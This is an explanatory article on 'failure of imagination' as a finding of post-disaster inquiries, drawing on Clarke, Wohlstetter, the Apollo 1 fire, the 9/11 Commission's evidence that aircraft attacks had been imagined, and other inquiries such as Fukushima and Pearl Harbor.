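# Failure of imagination as a finding of post-disaster inquiries

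## What the finding claims and where the phrase comes from

Official investigators, politicians and commentators use the phrase "failure of imagination" to explain why an institution did not prevent a disaster. They claim that the people responsible for safety did not conceive of a danger, or did not treat it as real, although they could have. The best-known example comes from the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US government and concluded in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. Others have since applied the phrase to the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

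A post-disaster inquiry is an official investigation, by a commission, legislature, court or agency, into why a disaster happened and why nobody prevented it. Its staff collect papers from before the event, and some of these may describe the event or something very like it. The 9/11 Commission found several such descriptions inside the government it was criticising. An account of this kind, published or internal, is a prior depiction, whether its author was a novelist, a forecaster or an official planning an exercise. If a prior depiction exists, somebody did imagine the disaster, so a finding of "failure of imagination" is either wrong or uses "imagination" in something other than its plainest sense.

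### Four different failures

In a hypothetical case, a river floods the basement of a riverside power station after a wet spring. The basement houses the switchgear (the equipment connecting the generators to the grid), and a city of 200,000 people has no electricity for five weeks. An inquiry reports a failure of imagination. At least four quite different sequences of events could have led to that finding.

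A finding of "failure of imagination" can describe several different histories. Suppose a river floods a building's basement. In one history, nobody had considered the possibility. The designers built above the highest flood in the local records, and the engineers, insurers and people living opposite never pictured water in the basement. In another, a maintenance engineer did picture it and sent a two-page memo to the regional office, but a clerk filed it under drainage and the directors never heard about it. In a third, the directors read the memo but dismissed it because the river hadn't flooded in sixty years and the sequence of events seemed far-fetched. In a fourth, they believed the memo but left the basement as it was. They may have expected only a wet floor and a weekend of pumping, or they may have understood the scale and put off the flood wall until next year's budget.

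| What went wrong | What an investigator would find | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody conceived of the flood | No mention of it in any file, inside or outside the company | People with time and licence to think up unfamiliar dangers |
| Somebody did, but the directors never heard | A memo, and no sign that it reached the board | A route from the engineer to the board |
| The directors heard but thought it unrealistic | Minutes that note the memo and set it aside | A way of judging likelihood that does not depend on how strange the event sounds |
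| The directors believed it but misjudged its scale or did not act | An entry in the risk register and a postponed budget line | A worked estimate of the damage, money, and a person with a duty to act |

In ordinary speech, "failure of imagination" describes only the case in which nobody thought of the danger. Misjudging the scale of an accepted danger comes close, since the directors pictured a flood but got its size wrong. Losing a memo is a failure of communication, and postponing the wall is a choice about money. A company that responds to the lost memo by trying to imagine more dangers will not fix the way it handles warnings. Blame also differs between the cases, because particular people decided to postpone the wall, while nobody in particular is at fault for a flood that nobody could picture. An official who has to explain a disaster therefore has some reason to prefer the word "imagination",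 so it is worth checking which case the evidence supports.

Institutions have a few methods for imagining a disaster before it happens. A scenario is a sequence of possible future events used to think through consequences, and is not necessarily a prediction. For the power station, it might begin with three weeks of rain, continue with the opening of a reservoir upstream, and end with water at the basement door at four in the morning. An indicator is an observable sign that a particular kind of attack or accident is in preparation or under way, such as a reading above a certain mark on a gauge twenty miles upstream. A red team is a group assigned to think or act as the adversary in order to expose weaknesses. The station's red team would play a saboteur, because a flood is not an adversary. In a tabletop exercise, officials sit together and say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. They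 may discover practical problems, such as that nobody in the room has the keys to the pump house.

### Clarke's narrower meaning

The British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke defined the phrase well before any of this. His book *Profiles of the Future*, published in 1962, grew out of essays he began in 1958, according to the Arthur C. Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. Clarke wanted to know why eminent scientists had so often declared an invention impossible shortly before somebody built it. In the chapter on the subject, reprinted in abridged form as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he distinguished two errors.

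Clarke called the first a failure of nerve, in which the expert has the facts but will not follow them to their conclusion. When the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible, several writers had already set out the basic facts of aeronautics, and Clarke thought that Newcomb lacked the courage to face them. A failure of imagination occurs when the expert has put all the known facts together correctly, but the vital facts are still undiscovered and he will not admit that they might exist. Clarke's main example was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Within decades they were doing so with the spectroscope, which identifies elements from the light they give off. Another example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who died five years before the first nuclear chain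 reaction. He made fun of people who predicted atomic power because he did not allow for a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start.

Clarke considered this second error less blameworthy and said that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope. Investigators use the phrase in nearly the opposite sense, to criticise officials for missing what they should have recognised from the evidence available at the time. Clarke's definitions would make that a failure of nerve, but they fit only loosely because he was concerned with what is possible. The directors of the power station never doubted that water could enter a basement. They had to judge whether it would, and a book about Pearl Harbor from the same year is more useful on that question.

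### Signals, noise and expectations

Japan attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, in December 1941, and a congressional inquiry published a huge record of the warnings in 1946. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter worked through the evidence and asked how the attack could have been such a complete surprise when so much information was available. To answer, she borrowed a distinction from communications engineering between signals, which are pieces of evidence pointing to the danger that actually arrives, and noise, which is all the surrounding information that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. She organized the book around these terms, with chapters called "Signals for Honolulu", "Noise in Honolulu" and "Signals and Noise at Home".

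Nothing marks a signal as important in advance. In the power station's files, the engineer's two pages lie among several hundred others about turbine blades, copper thieves and a crack in the chimney, many of them just as urgent in tone. It becomes clear which pages mattered only after the flood. Wohlstetter added that people tend to notice the signals that support what they already expect of an enemy, so before the event they judge signals more by their expectations than by the evidence.

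Her distinction also explains why inquiries are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Psychologists have since measured this effect in experiments. An investigator who knows that the basement flooded goes straight to the drainage file and reads the memo as a prediction. An earlier description of the danger is therefore weak evidence that the directors should have acted. Investigators would also want to know how many other dangers the directors' staff described just as vividly, and how many of those never happened.

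The economist Thomas Schelling shifted the emphasis in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book. He worried less about a lack of skill in reading signals than about a "poverty of expectations", the habit of dwelling on a few dangers that are familiar but may not be likely. The bookseller Powell's reproduces the passage in its description of the book. Schelling described the failure before Pearl Harbor as cumulative and widespread, and thought that a government's surprise includes everything that contributes to its failure to anticipate.

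Schelling also gave a mechanism. Planners, he wrote in the foreword, "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). A contingency that nobody has studied looks strange, so people judge it improbable, and so nobody studies it. They can reason this way without ever considering evidence about how likely it actually is.

Schelling had a good answer to the objection that the attack really was improbable. He conceded that it was a long shot for Japan, but so was any war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack no longer looked reckless. Planners should therefore have asked how likely the attack was if war came. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that they put the chance of war at one in ten and the chance of an attack on Hawaii, if war came, at one in two. The overall chance of an attack is then one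 in twenty, which is easy to dismiss. When war becomes nearly certain, that chance rises to about one in two, but only a planner who has already done the calculation will notice. Schelling thought the planners had also forgotten that a force stationed as a deterrent makes an excellent target.

His "poverty of expectations" is closer than Clarke's definition to what later officials meant, and they read him. Donald Rumsfeld, US defence secretary in September 2001, cites the foreword in the notes to chapter 25, "The Agony of Surprise". As a young congressman, Rumsfeld had also attended one of the hearings to which popular accounts trace the phrase "failure of imagination".

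### Frank Borman and the Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire inside a sealed Apollo spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal at Cape Kennedy. The rocket carried no fuel, but the cabin contained a lot of nylon and was filled with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. The astronaut Frank Borman sat on the board that reviewed the accident and presented its findings to both houses of Congress in April. Writers often credit him with telling Congress that the cause was a failure of imagination.

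The hearing record gives this little support. The US House of Representatives' *Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident* (1967) records Borman explaining to a subcommittee on the evening of 10 April that none of the astronauts had given "serious concern to a fire in a spacecraft", which he called the crux of the problem. He did not use the phrase in that explanation, or the next day in the US Senate's *Apollo Accident* (1967), when Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked how the precautions had slipped. He told her that nobody in the test organisation had considered the test hazardous, and that this was "the unfortunate trap through which we fell". The House hearings continued on five more days, the last on 10 May, so he may have used the phrase on another occasion.

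A likelier origin is HBO's 1998 drama series *From the Earth to the Moon*, which staged the inquiry. In the dialogue given on IMDb's page for the series, a senator asks what caused the fire, and Borman's character answers, "A failure of imagination," adding that everyone had feared a fire in space, 180 miles from terra firma. The real Borman said something similar to the House. Congressman Karth had suggested that fire was less of a worry in flight, where cabin pressure is lower, and Borman replied that a fire 180 miles from terra firma mattered more than one on a launch pad. "Unless you are locked in, Colonel," said Karth, and Borman agreed. The scriptwriters probably worked from the record, moved the remark to the Senate and added the summary themselves. Time's *Space Blind Spot* quotes a senior NASA engineer using a different expression at the time: "It was our blind spot."

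The drama also simplified what NASA had known. Its Borman says that no one imagined a fire on the ground. The real Borman told Rumsfeld and other members of the US House of Representatives that before his Gemini 7 flight he and his colleagues had studied fire in orbit at length, knew of fires at two military research sites, and had decided to respond to a fire by venting the cabin or using a water pistol. A rule already required combustible material to be kept twelve inches from possible sources of ignition. The Apollo 1 crew had complained in August 1966 about the quantity of flammable netting and Velcro in the cabin. According to Time's *Space Locking the Fire Doors*, engineers had tested the materials in pure oxygen, but at 5 pounds per square inch and not at the pressure used on the pad. In the same article, NASA's deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, says that six years of successful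 missions had helped to dull the agency's alertness.

So people at NASA knew the ingredients and had thought hard about fire in one setting, but they missed the combination in another, partly for a clerical reason. The review board's chairman, Floyd Thompson, told the US Senate committee that the criteria for a hazardous test depended on the presence of hypergolic fuels, which ignite on contact with each other. The same spacecraft had counted as hazardous in a vacuum chamber because of the chamber itself. When another senator asked whether a wrong decision had caused the fire, Thompson said it was "an error in judgment in identifying how great the risk was". That makes Apollo 1 more like the case of the directors who expected a wet floor than that of the designers who never thought of the river.

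Borman's own words were more exact than the script's, and harder on himself. He told Senator Stephen Young in the same US Senate hearing, "We did not consider this problem sufficiently for test on the ground." When Young suggested that hindsight now revealed negligence, Borman said he guessed one could call it that. He attributed the oversight to more than 3,000 hours of testing in pure oxygen.

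## The 9/11 Commission's evidence that the attack had been imagined

NASA's engineers had thought hard about fire in orbit but overlooked the risk on the launch pad. The 9/11 Commission found a similar problem in a much larger organisation. Between 1994 and 2001, officials at the White House, the Secret Service, the Justice Department, the aviation regulator and the air-defence command all considered that someone might use an aircraft as a weapon. The five Republican and five Democratic commissioners, who presented their report without dissent, described these episodes in the same chapter where they blamed a failure of imagination.

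Near the start of the chapter *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the 9/11 commissioners name four kinds of failure: in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In their view, the policy failure was that two administrations had never made terrorism their overriding security concern. The capabilities failure was that the government went after al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist organisation, with institutions left over from the Cold War. The management failure was that agencies did not pool what they knew or settle whose job it was to act. The commissioners do not rank the four failures there, but they wrote in the report's executive summary that "the most important failure was one of imagination".

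The next sentence of the summary best shows what the commissioners meant by a failure of imagination: "We do not believe leaders understood the gravity of the threat." It concerns how dangerous al Qaeda was and does not mention aircraft. The chapter's section on imagination discusses both. In the first half, the commissioners ask whether leaders grasped how many people al Qaeda might kill. In the second, they use aircraft as a test case and ask why the idea of using them as weapons, which had occurred to several officials, never led to a warning or a defence. These are separate questions, since a government could get either one right and still fail on the other.

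### How large the danger looked

Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. The government took them seriously, but in the late 1990s it put orders of magnitude more effort into containing Serbia than into countering them. As far as the commissioners could determine, no US polling organisation asked about terrorism in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001.

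The intelligence agencies had once described the threat well. In July 1995 they distributed a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal assessment for senior officials across the government, which predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States. The estimate listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points, and warned that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had wanted to kill many people rather than achieve a more traditional political goal. A six-page update in 1997 mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, although the agencies had learned by then that he ran his own organisation. They completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the attacks. In July 2001 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessment, and its new chief reported for duty on 10 September.

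In a book published a few months before the attacks, the centre's head of analysis until 1999 argued against organising counterterrorism around "catastrophic" or "grand" terrorism. He wrote that such labels did not describe most of the terrorism the country was likely to face, or most of its costs. He was right about most of the terrorism but not necessarily about the costs, because one rare attack can do more damage than all the common ones combined.

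Presidents Clinton and Bush and their senior advisers told the commissioners that they had understood bin Laden was a danger. The commissioners accepted this, but they doubted that the two presidents had understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon, given "the character and pace of their policy efforts". The commissioners inferred this from the leaders' actions, but leaders can be slow to act for other reasons. The commissioners hedged the inference, writing that the threat had not yet become compelling "at some level that is hard to define".

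The Commission's most striking evidence is an angry note that Richard Clarke sent on 4 September 2001 to Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser. Clarke coordinated counterterrorism policy at the White House under Clinton and Bush, and pressed harder than almost anyone for action. He wrote that the real question for Rice and her colleagues was "Is al Qida a big deal?" One school of thought regarded it as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, and another as the spearhead of radical Islam. He challenged her to imagine the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans. The 9/11 Commission Report notes that he "did not write 'thousands'", though the attacks a week later killed nearly 3,000 people.

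The word "hundreds" in Clarke's memo is weak evidence of what he could imagine, because he wanted to persuade sceptics and may have picked a number they would believe. Still, if even he wrote "hundreds" when he was trying to alarm people, his less worried colleagues were probably not thinking of thousands.

### Plots, reports and a commission on air safety

The first of the aircraft episodes is the 1994 hijacking of an airliner by an Algerian group. The commissioners thought the hijackers most likely intended to blow it up over Paris but may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The evidence for the Eiffel Tower plan is weak, since it comes from press speculation about what a passenger said the hijackers had discussed. In the same year, a private plane crashed on the south lawn of the White House.

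Early in 1995, police in Manila uncovered a plot to blow up a dozen US airliners over the Pacific. The organiser was Ramzi Yousef, who had also organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. His accomplice, Abdul Hakim Murad, expressed the idea of using a plane as a weapon more clearly when he told the Philippine authorities that he and Yousef had discussed flying one into CIA headquarters.

After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, President Clinton put Vice President Al Gore in charge of a review of aviation security. Gore's commission consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings or the use of aircraft as weapons. It dealt mainly with bombs smuggled on board, the method of the Manila plot. Officials had evidently absorbed Yousef and Murad's plan, but not the ideas the pair had only talked about. The report did criticise lax screening of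 passengers and their carry-on items, a weakness that the hijackers of 2001 exploited.

Two more reports reached the intelligence agencies in 1998. In August they heard of a Libyan plan to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. In September a source who had walked into an American consulate in East Asia described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. The agencies could not corroborate either report. An aviation security official considered the Libyan plan improbable because Libya had no aircraft with enough range, and the regulator closed its file a year later. The lack of range ruled out a flight from Libya, but not an attack by people who boarded a plane in the United States.

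On 4 December 1998 the President's Daily Brief, the CIA's digest for the president and a few others, reported that bin Laden was involved in planning a hijacking to free prisoners, among them Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh". The commissioners remark that this brought attention back to traditional hostage-taking. In a traditional hijacking, the hijackers value the plane and passengers because they can exchange them for something, and officials repeatedly made that assumption in what they wrote over the next three years.

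### The Learjet exercise

Richard Clarke had worried about an attack from the air since at least the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. He testified publicly to the commission on 24 March 2004 (CNN transcript) that he inspected the security arrangements a month or two before the games and was shocked that the FBI had arranged no air defence. The Defense Department would not contribute, so he assembled a makeshift system with equipment from the Treasury.

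Clarke then tried to make the arrangement permanent for Washington, with missiles, anti-aircraft guns, radar and helicopters to protect the Capitol and the White House. The Secret Service drew up the plans and argued for them. Describing how colleagues received the idea, Clarke told the commissioners that if you recommend such a system before there has been a 9/11, "people tend to think you're nuts". The plan failed because the Treasury, which then included the Secret Service, would not approve it and the White House budget office would not fund it.

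In 1998 Clarke chaired a tabletop exercise to show how inadequate the existing defences were. In the scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards a target in Washington. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the Secret Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, what they could do. The Pentagon's officials said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base, but they would need rules of engagement from the president and had no mechanism for getting them. The exercise ended without a clear resolution.

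The officials had found a specific gap in the procedure for getting permission to fire, and it was still there on 11 September 2001. The authorisation to shoot down hijacked aircraft reached the regional air-defence sector 28 minutes after the last of the four planes had crashed in Pennsylvania. Even then nobody passed it on to the fighter pilots, whose only orders were to identify the aircraft by type and tail number. Unlike the real attack, the Learjet scenario involved one small private jet and a cargo of explosives, but those differences hardly affect the procedure. This episode is the chapter's best evidence that imagining an attack can teach an institution something useful, and it is also good evidence that an institution can fail to act on what it learned for three years.

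### "An option of last resort"

The FAA's security intelligence office came closest to describing the method used on 9/11. In August 1999 its analysts wrote a paper on the threat of hijackings by bin Laden, which the commissioners praise as a solid summary of the available information. One of its main scenarios was a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts considered this unlikely and called it "an option of last resort", because it offered no opportunity for the dialogue al Qaeda would need to obtain the release of Rahman and other prisoners.

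The FAA analysts' reasoning was valid. If hijackers want to trade hostages for prisoners, killing the hostages and themselves at the outset defeats the purpose. But the reasoning rested entirely on the premise that they wanted a trade, and government files already held evidence against it. The 1995 National Intelligence Estimate had said that the World Trade Center bombers wanted to kill in large numbers. In August 1998, al Qaeda had attacked two US embassies in East Africa with truck bombs and asked for nothing in exchange. The FAA's analysts had pictured the right event and then dismissed it because they were wrong about what the enemy wanted, and more vivid scenarios would not have corrected that error. The commissioners suggest that analysts elsewhere could have shed some light on what kind of dialogue al Qaeda wanted, but the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijackings.

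The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) also considered that aircraft might be used as weapons and designed exercises around that threat. Its planners had no intelligence of such a plot. They imagined planes arriving from overseas, perhaps carrying a weapon of mass destruction, and assumed there would be time to identify the target and send up interceptors. One proposal for an exercise in 2001 had a hijacked foreign airliner crashing into the Pentagon. The organisers dropped it early in the planning because they thought it was too unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

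Calling the proposal "too unrealistic" is a nearly pure example of the confusion Schelling described between the unfamiliar and the improbable, though the complaint about distraction was reasonable enough in an exercise about Korea. The proposal might not have helped anyway, because it shared NORAD's assumption that the danger came from abroad. Clarke's exercise, which involved a flight from Atlanta, had avoided that assumption. On the day of the attacks, the official procedures were still suited to the older kind of hijacking. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*, they were based on the presumptions that the hijacked plane would be easy to identify, that there would be time to consult up the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not be on a suicide mission. Fighters were to follow the plane discreetly from five miles behind.

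In March 2000 a trial attorney at the Justice Department, apparently on his own initiative, wrote 34 pages on the legal problems of shooting down a civilian aircraft over the United States. He reasoned that a fuelled Boeing 747 could destroy almost any building in the world. That was a better estimate of the possible damage than any the commissioners quote from the counterterrorism agencies. They call his analysis prescient but don't mention anyone acting on it. Clarke's interagency group had met early that year, largely to discuss a possible al Qaeda hijacking. A few months before that meeting, EgyptAir Flight 990 had crashed off Massachusetts, most plausibly because one of its pilots deliberately flew it into the sea.

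Listed together, these episodes look like a series of missed warnings partly because the commissioners knew what to search for. They found roughly a dozen across seven years. Clarke told them that reports of threats from al Qaeda and other terrorists had numbered in the tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands. The information about al Qaeda using aircraft as weapons was five or six years old and had not, to his knowledge, recurred, so he thought the analysts could be forgiven. He was describing what Wohlstetter called noise, though he had good reason to wish that others had listened to him. Noise is a better excuse for some people than for others. An analyst with 10,000 reports may well overlook one about a Libyan plane, but the officials at the Learjet exercise, the FAA and NORAD's planners had already noticed the idea and were discussing it explicitly.

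### Tom Clancy and *The Lone Gunmen*

Richard Clarke told the commissioners that his awareness of the danger from aircraft came more from Tom Clancy's military thrillers than from intelligence agencies' warnings. The chapter gives no title, but the obvious candidate is *Debt of Honor*, published in 1994, two years before the Atlanta Olympics. At the end of the novel, a Japanese airline captain who has lost family members in a short war with the United States flies a Boeing 747 into the Capitol during a joint session of Congress, killing the president and most of the country's legislators. The Capitol was one of the buildings that Clarke later wanted to defend with missiles.

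Clarke's remark is good evidence that a novel can make an official aware of a danger, but of little more, because he made it years afterwards and nobody can check how he would have thought without the novels. The 9/11 Commission Report qualifies the remark by adding that Clarke "did not, or could not," press the government to improve the defences of airliners against hijacking, or to put air defence against suicide hijackers on the national agenda.

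The first episode of *The Lone Gunmen*, a short-lived spin-off from *The X-Files*, came closer to the actual target. It aired on Fox on 4 March 2001, six months before the attacks. According to Inverse's summary, one of the heroes discovers a conspiracy within the US government to crash a commercial airliner into the World Trade Center. The plotters want an excuse for a war that will increase arms sales, and they use secret technology to override the computers of a Boeing 727. The heroes break the override at the last minute, and the pilot pulls up and narrowly misses the tower.

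Hardly anyone remembered the episode after the attacks. TV Guide's Michael Ausiello reported that the parallel was not widely covered until an industry newsletter pointed it out in June 2002. In SlashFilm's *The X-Files' Lone Gunmen Spin-Off Show May Have Predicted 9/11*, co-writer Frank Spotnitz recalls thinking of the episode as soon as he saw the news on 11 September, but finding over the following months that almost nobody else had made the connection. If viewers and critics did not recall the episode even during the television coverage of the attacks, it is hard to believe that it had put anyone on guard beforehand.

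Both stories also leave out the problem that the real plotters had to solve, which was finding pilots. Clancy's attacker is already an airline captain, and the conspirators in *The Lone Gunmen* control the plane from outside. Al Qaeda had to send men to flight school. Someone who took either story entirely seriously might have asked for anti-aircraft guns around the Capitol or better protection of aircraft computers, but would have had no reason to check flight schools, such as the one in Minnesota.

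### Rice's statement

At a press briefing on 16 May 2002, Rice gave the best-known denial that anyone could have foreseen the attack. Reporters had just learned that President Bush received a document on 6 August 2001 that mentioned bin Laden and hijacking, and one of them asked why this was not an intelligence failure. Rice answered, "I don't think anybody could have predicted" that these people would use a hijacked airplane as a missile. She said the reporting before the attacks had all been about traditional hijacking. In the White House transcript, *National Security Advisor Holds Press Briefing* (2002), she describes the August document as a page and a half of mostly historical analysis that mentioned hijacking twice and suggested its purpose might be to free the Blind Sheikh. The 1998 idea that hijackers would take hostages was therefore still in circulation five weeks before the attacks.

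Reporters in the room already knew of counterexamples. One asked whether the August document had discussed the Philippine investigation and the idea of flying a plane into the CIA building, or the plot against the Eiffel Tower. Rice did not dispute that there had been such plots, but said they had not come up in the briefing. Another reporter asked whether the threats against the July 2001 G-8 summit, which Bush attended, had involved an airplane filled with explosives. Rice said that there had been many potential methods and that the most troubling part was the targets, such as the president.

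Four months later, Rice gave up the broader claim. "Somebody did imagine it," she told a reporter on 20 September 2002 (White House, *Remarks by the National Security Advisor Dr. Condoleezza Rice*, 2002). She said that the reports dated from 1998, before the administration took office, and that she had learned of them only after her May briefing. She also asked how anyone was supposed to weigh such a report against hundreds of others about car bombs.

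The May statement was wrong as a claim about what anybody could have foreseen, but it is more defensible as a claim about what had reached Rice. The commissioners do not show that anyone had told her about Murad's remark, the Libyan report or the FAA's paper. The G-8 summit in Genoa is harder to reconcile with her statement, because it took place less than two months before the attacks and the commissioners record that Clarke was worried about aircraft there. But Genoa was a known event on a known date, and the reported danger was to the leaders attending it. Rice could have been aware of that danger without connecting it with passenger flights inside the United States. "Predicted" is also a stronger word than "imagined", and nobody in the Commission's account had expected the attack to happen.

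### Four steps and a flight school

In the decades after Pearl Harbor the US intelligence agencies developed careful methods for detecting a surprise attack, mainly with the Soviet Union in mind. The commissioners interviewed several leading practitioners and boiled the methods down to four steps:

1. Imagine how an attack might be launched.
2. Identify indicators connected to the most dangerous possibilities.
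3. Collect intelligence on those indicators, where feasible.
4. Adopt defences that would deflect the attack, or at least give earlier warning of it.

The commissioners then applied the steps to an attack with aircraft. The Counterterrorist Center could have begun with a red team playing al Qaeda and listing what the plotters needed. The commissioners believe the team would soon have noticed that the hard part was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die doing it, which terrorists had never managed before. The centre did no such analysis, even though suicide attacks had become a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists.

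Plotters who lack a pilot have to train one, so the indicator to look for is a suspected terrorist who is learning to fly large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator. The third step would have been to tell the FBI, the CIA and other agencies to report anything of the kind. Nobody did this, so when two such reports arrived in the summer of 2001 there was nothing to compare them with. In July an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona. On 16 August agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui on immigration charges, after he aroused suspicion at a flight school by asking for fast-track training on large jets.

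Later that month CIA staff briefed their director, George Tenet, on Moussaoui's arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". This was the missing indicator, but the briefing had no effect on the government's warnings. Tenet knew about the Moussaoui investigation weeks before the FBI's assistant director for counterterrorism did, and the FBI's acting director heard of the arrest only on 11 September. Clarke, who had asked the agencies to tell him about anything that looked slightly unusual, testified that nobody told him about the arrest.

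For the fourth step, the commissioners name measures that any serious study of a suicide hijacking could have suggested. Airlines could have strengthened cockpit doors. The FAA could have put air marshals on domestic flights, extended its no-fly lists, and searched the passengers its computer system selected for extra attention. In practice, selection led only to closer checks on their baggage. The FAA could also have warned crews that in some hijackings cooperation would not save the passengers. Existing training told crews to avoid confrontation, which was sensible if the hijackers wanted to bargain.

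The commissioners concluded that the methods for preventing a surprise attack "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". They made an important exception for analysts' regular use of such methods on al Qaeda's efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The government therefore had people who could do this work and took mass killing by terrorists seriously, but they were studying other weapons. The Counterterrorist Center had taken over responsibility for warning about terrorism, but most of its 30 to 40 analysts dealt with intelligence collection. The FAA reacted to specific and credible threats. Nobody had the job of looking for weaknesses inside the United States and asking how an enemy might use them.

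The flight-school example is persuasive, but the commissioners wrote it already knowing how the hijackers had learned to fly. A red team in 1999 might also have proposed coercing or recruiting an airline pilot, or using a small plane packed with explosives. Each would have had its own indicators, so flight training would have been one of several things to watch. Still, the team could have worked out the need for a pilot from the scenario itself, without knowing the outcome. There would also have been time to use the indicator, because three of the four future pilots had arrived in the United States and begun training by the summer of 2000. But an indicator that applies to suspected terrorists works only once somebody is suspicious, as the staff at Moussaoui's flight school were. The commissioners did not claim that the four steps would have stopped the attack, and wrote in the summary that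 they could not know whether any single step or series of steps would have defeated the plotters.

### Which of the four failures the evidence supports

The Commission's own evidence contradicts the plain meaning of "failure of imagination", that nobody conceived of the danger. The commissioners wrote that the possibility of a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". At most, one could claim that nobody had conceived of the exact plan, with four airliners hijacked within the United States on one morning, but an institution could strengthen cockpit doors without knowing the exact plan.

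Some of the evidence resembles the power station's lost memo. The Justice Department attorney's analysis, the Arizona report and news of Moussaoui's arrest did not reach the people who might have combined them, and Rice says the reports from 1998 did not either. The commissioners treated most of this as a failure of management. The FAA's paper and NORAD's discarded exercise are more like the case in which the directors read the memo and thought the flood unrealistic. They are the clearest examples of officials considering the method of attack and rejecting it as a serious possibility.

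Most of the evidence concerns the remaining failure, in which people accept a danger but misjudge its scale or do not act. The sentence in the executive summary and Clarke's "hundreds" are both about scale. His plan for defending Washington lapsed because it lacked money and approval. The Learjet exercise ended without a decision about a known gap. Two presidents said that they had understood the danger from bin Laden, but the commissioners could not reconcile the scale of either president's response with that understanding. Critics have since argued that "imagination" is the wrong name for this kind of failure.

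The commissioners' use of the word "imagination" is defensible because they used it broadly. They wanted the government to work on "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and they added that this would take more than an expert who could imagine aircraft as weapons. The government had already had several such experts. In the commissioners' account, it lacked anyone with the duty to take an expert's idea and work out what the attackers would need, who should watch for it, and what defences to put in place.

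## What other disaster inquiries found about imagination

The 9/11 commissioners concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination, even though they found that several officials had imagined the attack. Investigators of other disasters have often described similar evidence in different words. To compare their findings, it helps to ask whether anyone had described the event beforehand, who had that description, and what cause the investigators named.

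The US Congress examined Pearl Harbor through its Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946). Japan's cabinet and parliament each set up an inquiry into the accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear power station, which a tsunami flooded in March 2011. Norway's 22 July Commission (2012) studied the 2011 attacks in which one man bombed the government offices in Oslo and then shot young people at a political camp on the island of Utøya, killing 77 people in all. Staff of the US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) reviewed what intelligence agencies had known before a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. In February 2025, the Israeli army published its investigations of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

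| Disaster | Description from before the event | Who held it | Cause the investigators named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | A dawn attack by carrier aircraft | The navy secretary and air commanders in Hawaii | Errors of judgement and poor administration |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A calculated wave of more than 15 metres | The plant's operator, and later the regulator | Cabinet's inquiry: poor preparation for rare events, and an operator short of "urgency and imagination". Parliament's inquiry: collusion between operator and regulators |
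| Oslo and Utøya, 2011 | A car bomb at the government offices, but hardly an attack on the camp | Security planners and the police | Failure to carry out measures already agreed |
| US Capitol, 2021 | Threats in tips and public posts | The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security | Failure to treat the threats as credible or to connect them, which the committee's chairman called a failure of imagination |
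| Covid-19 in the UK, 2020 | Exercises on influenza and on a coronavirus | Health officials | Planning for the wrong pandemic |
| Hamas attack, 2023 | Hamas's own plan | Israeli military intelligence | Mistaken beliefs about what Hamas wanted and could do |

Somebody had described at least part of every event in the table before it happened. The shooting on Utøya comes closest to an exception. Investigators or their chairmen brought up imagination in three of the six cases, but never to claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

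### Possible, but not probable

In January 1941 the US navy secretary, Frank Knox, warned the secretary of war that hostilities with Japan might easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. In March the air commanders in Hawaii, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and most dangerous attack would come from carrier aircraft, perhaps at dawn. Knox's *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, written for President Roosevelt that December and published by the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack, called the attack "a complete surprise" to both services and blamed most of the damage on their lack of readiness.

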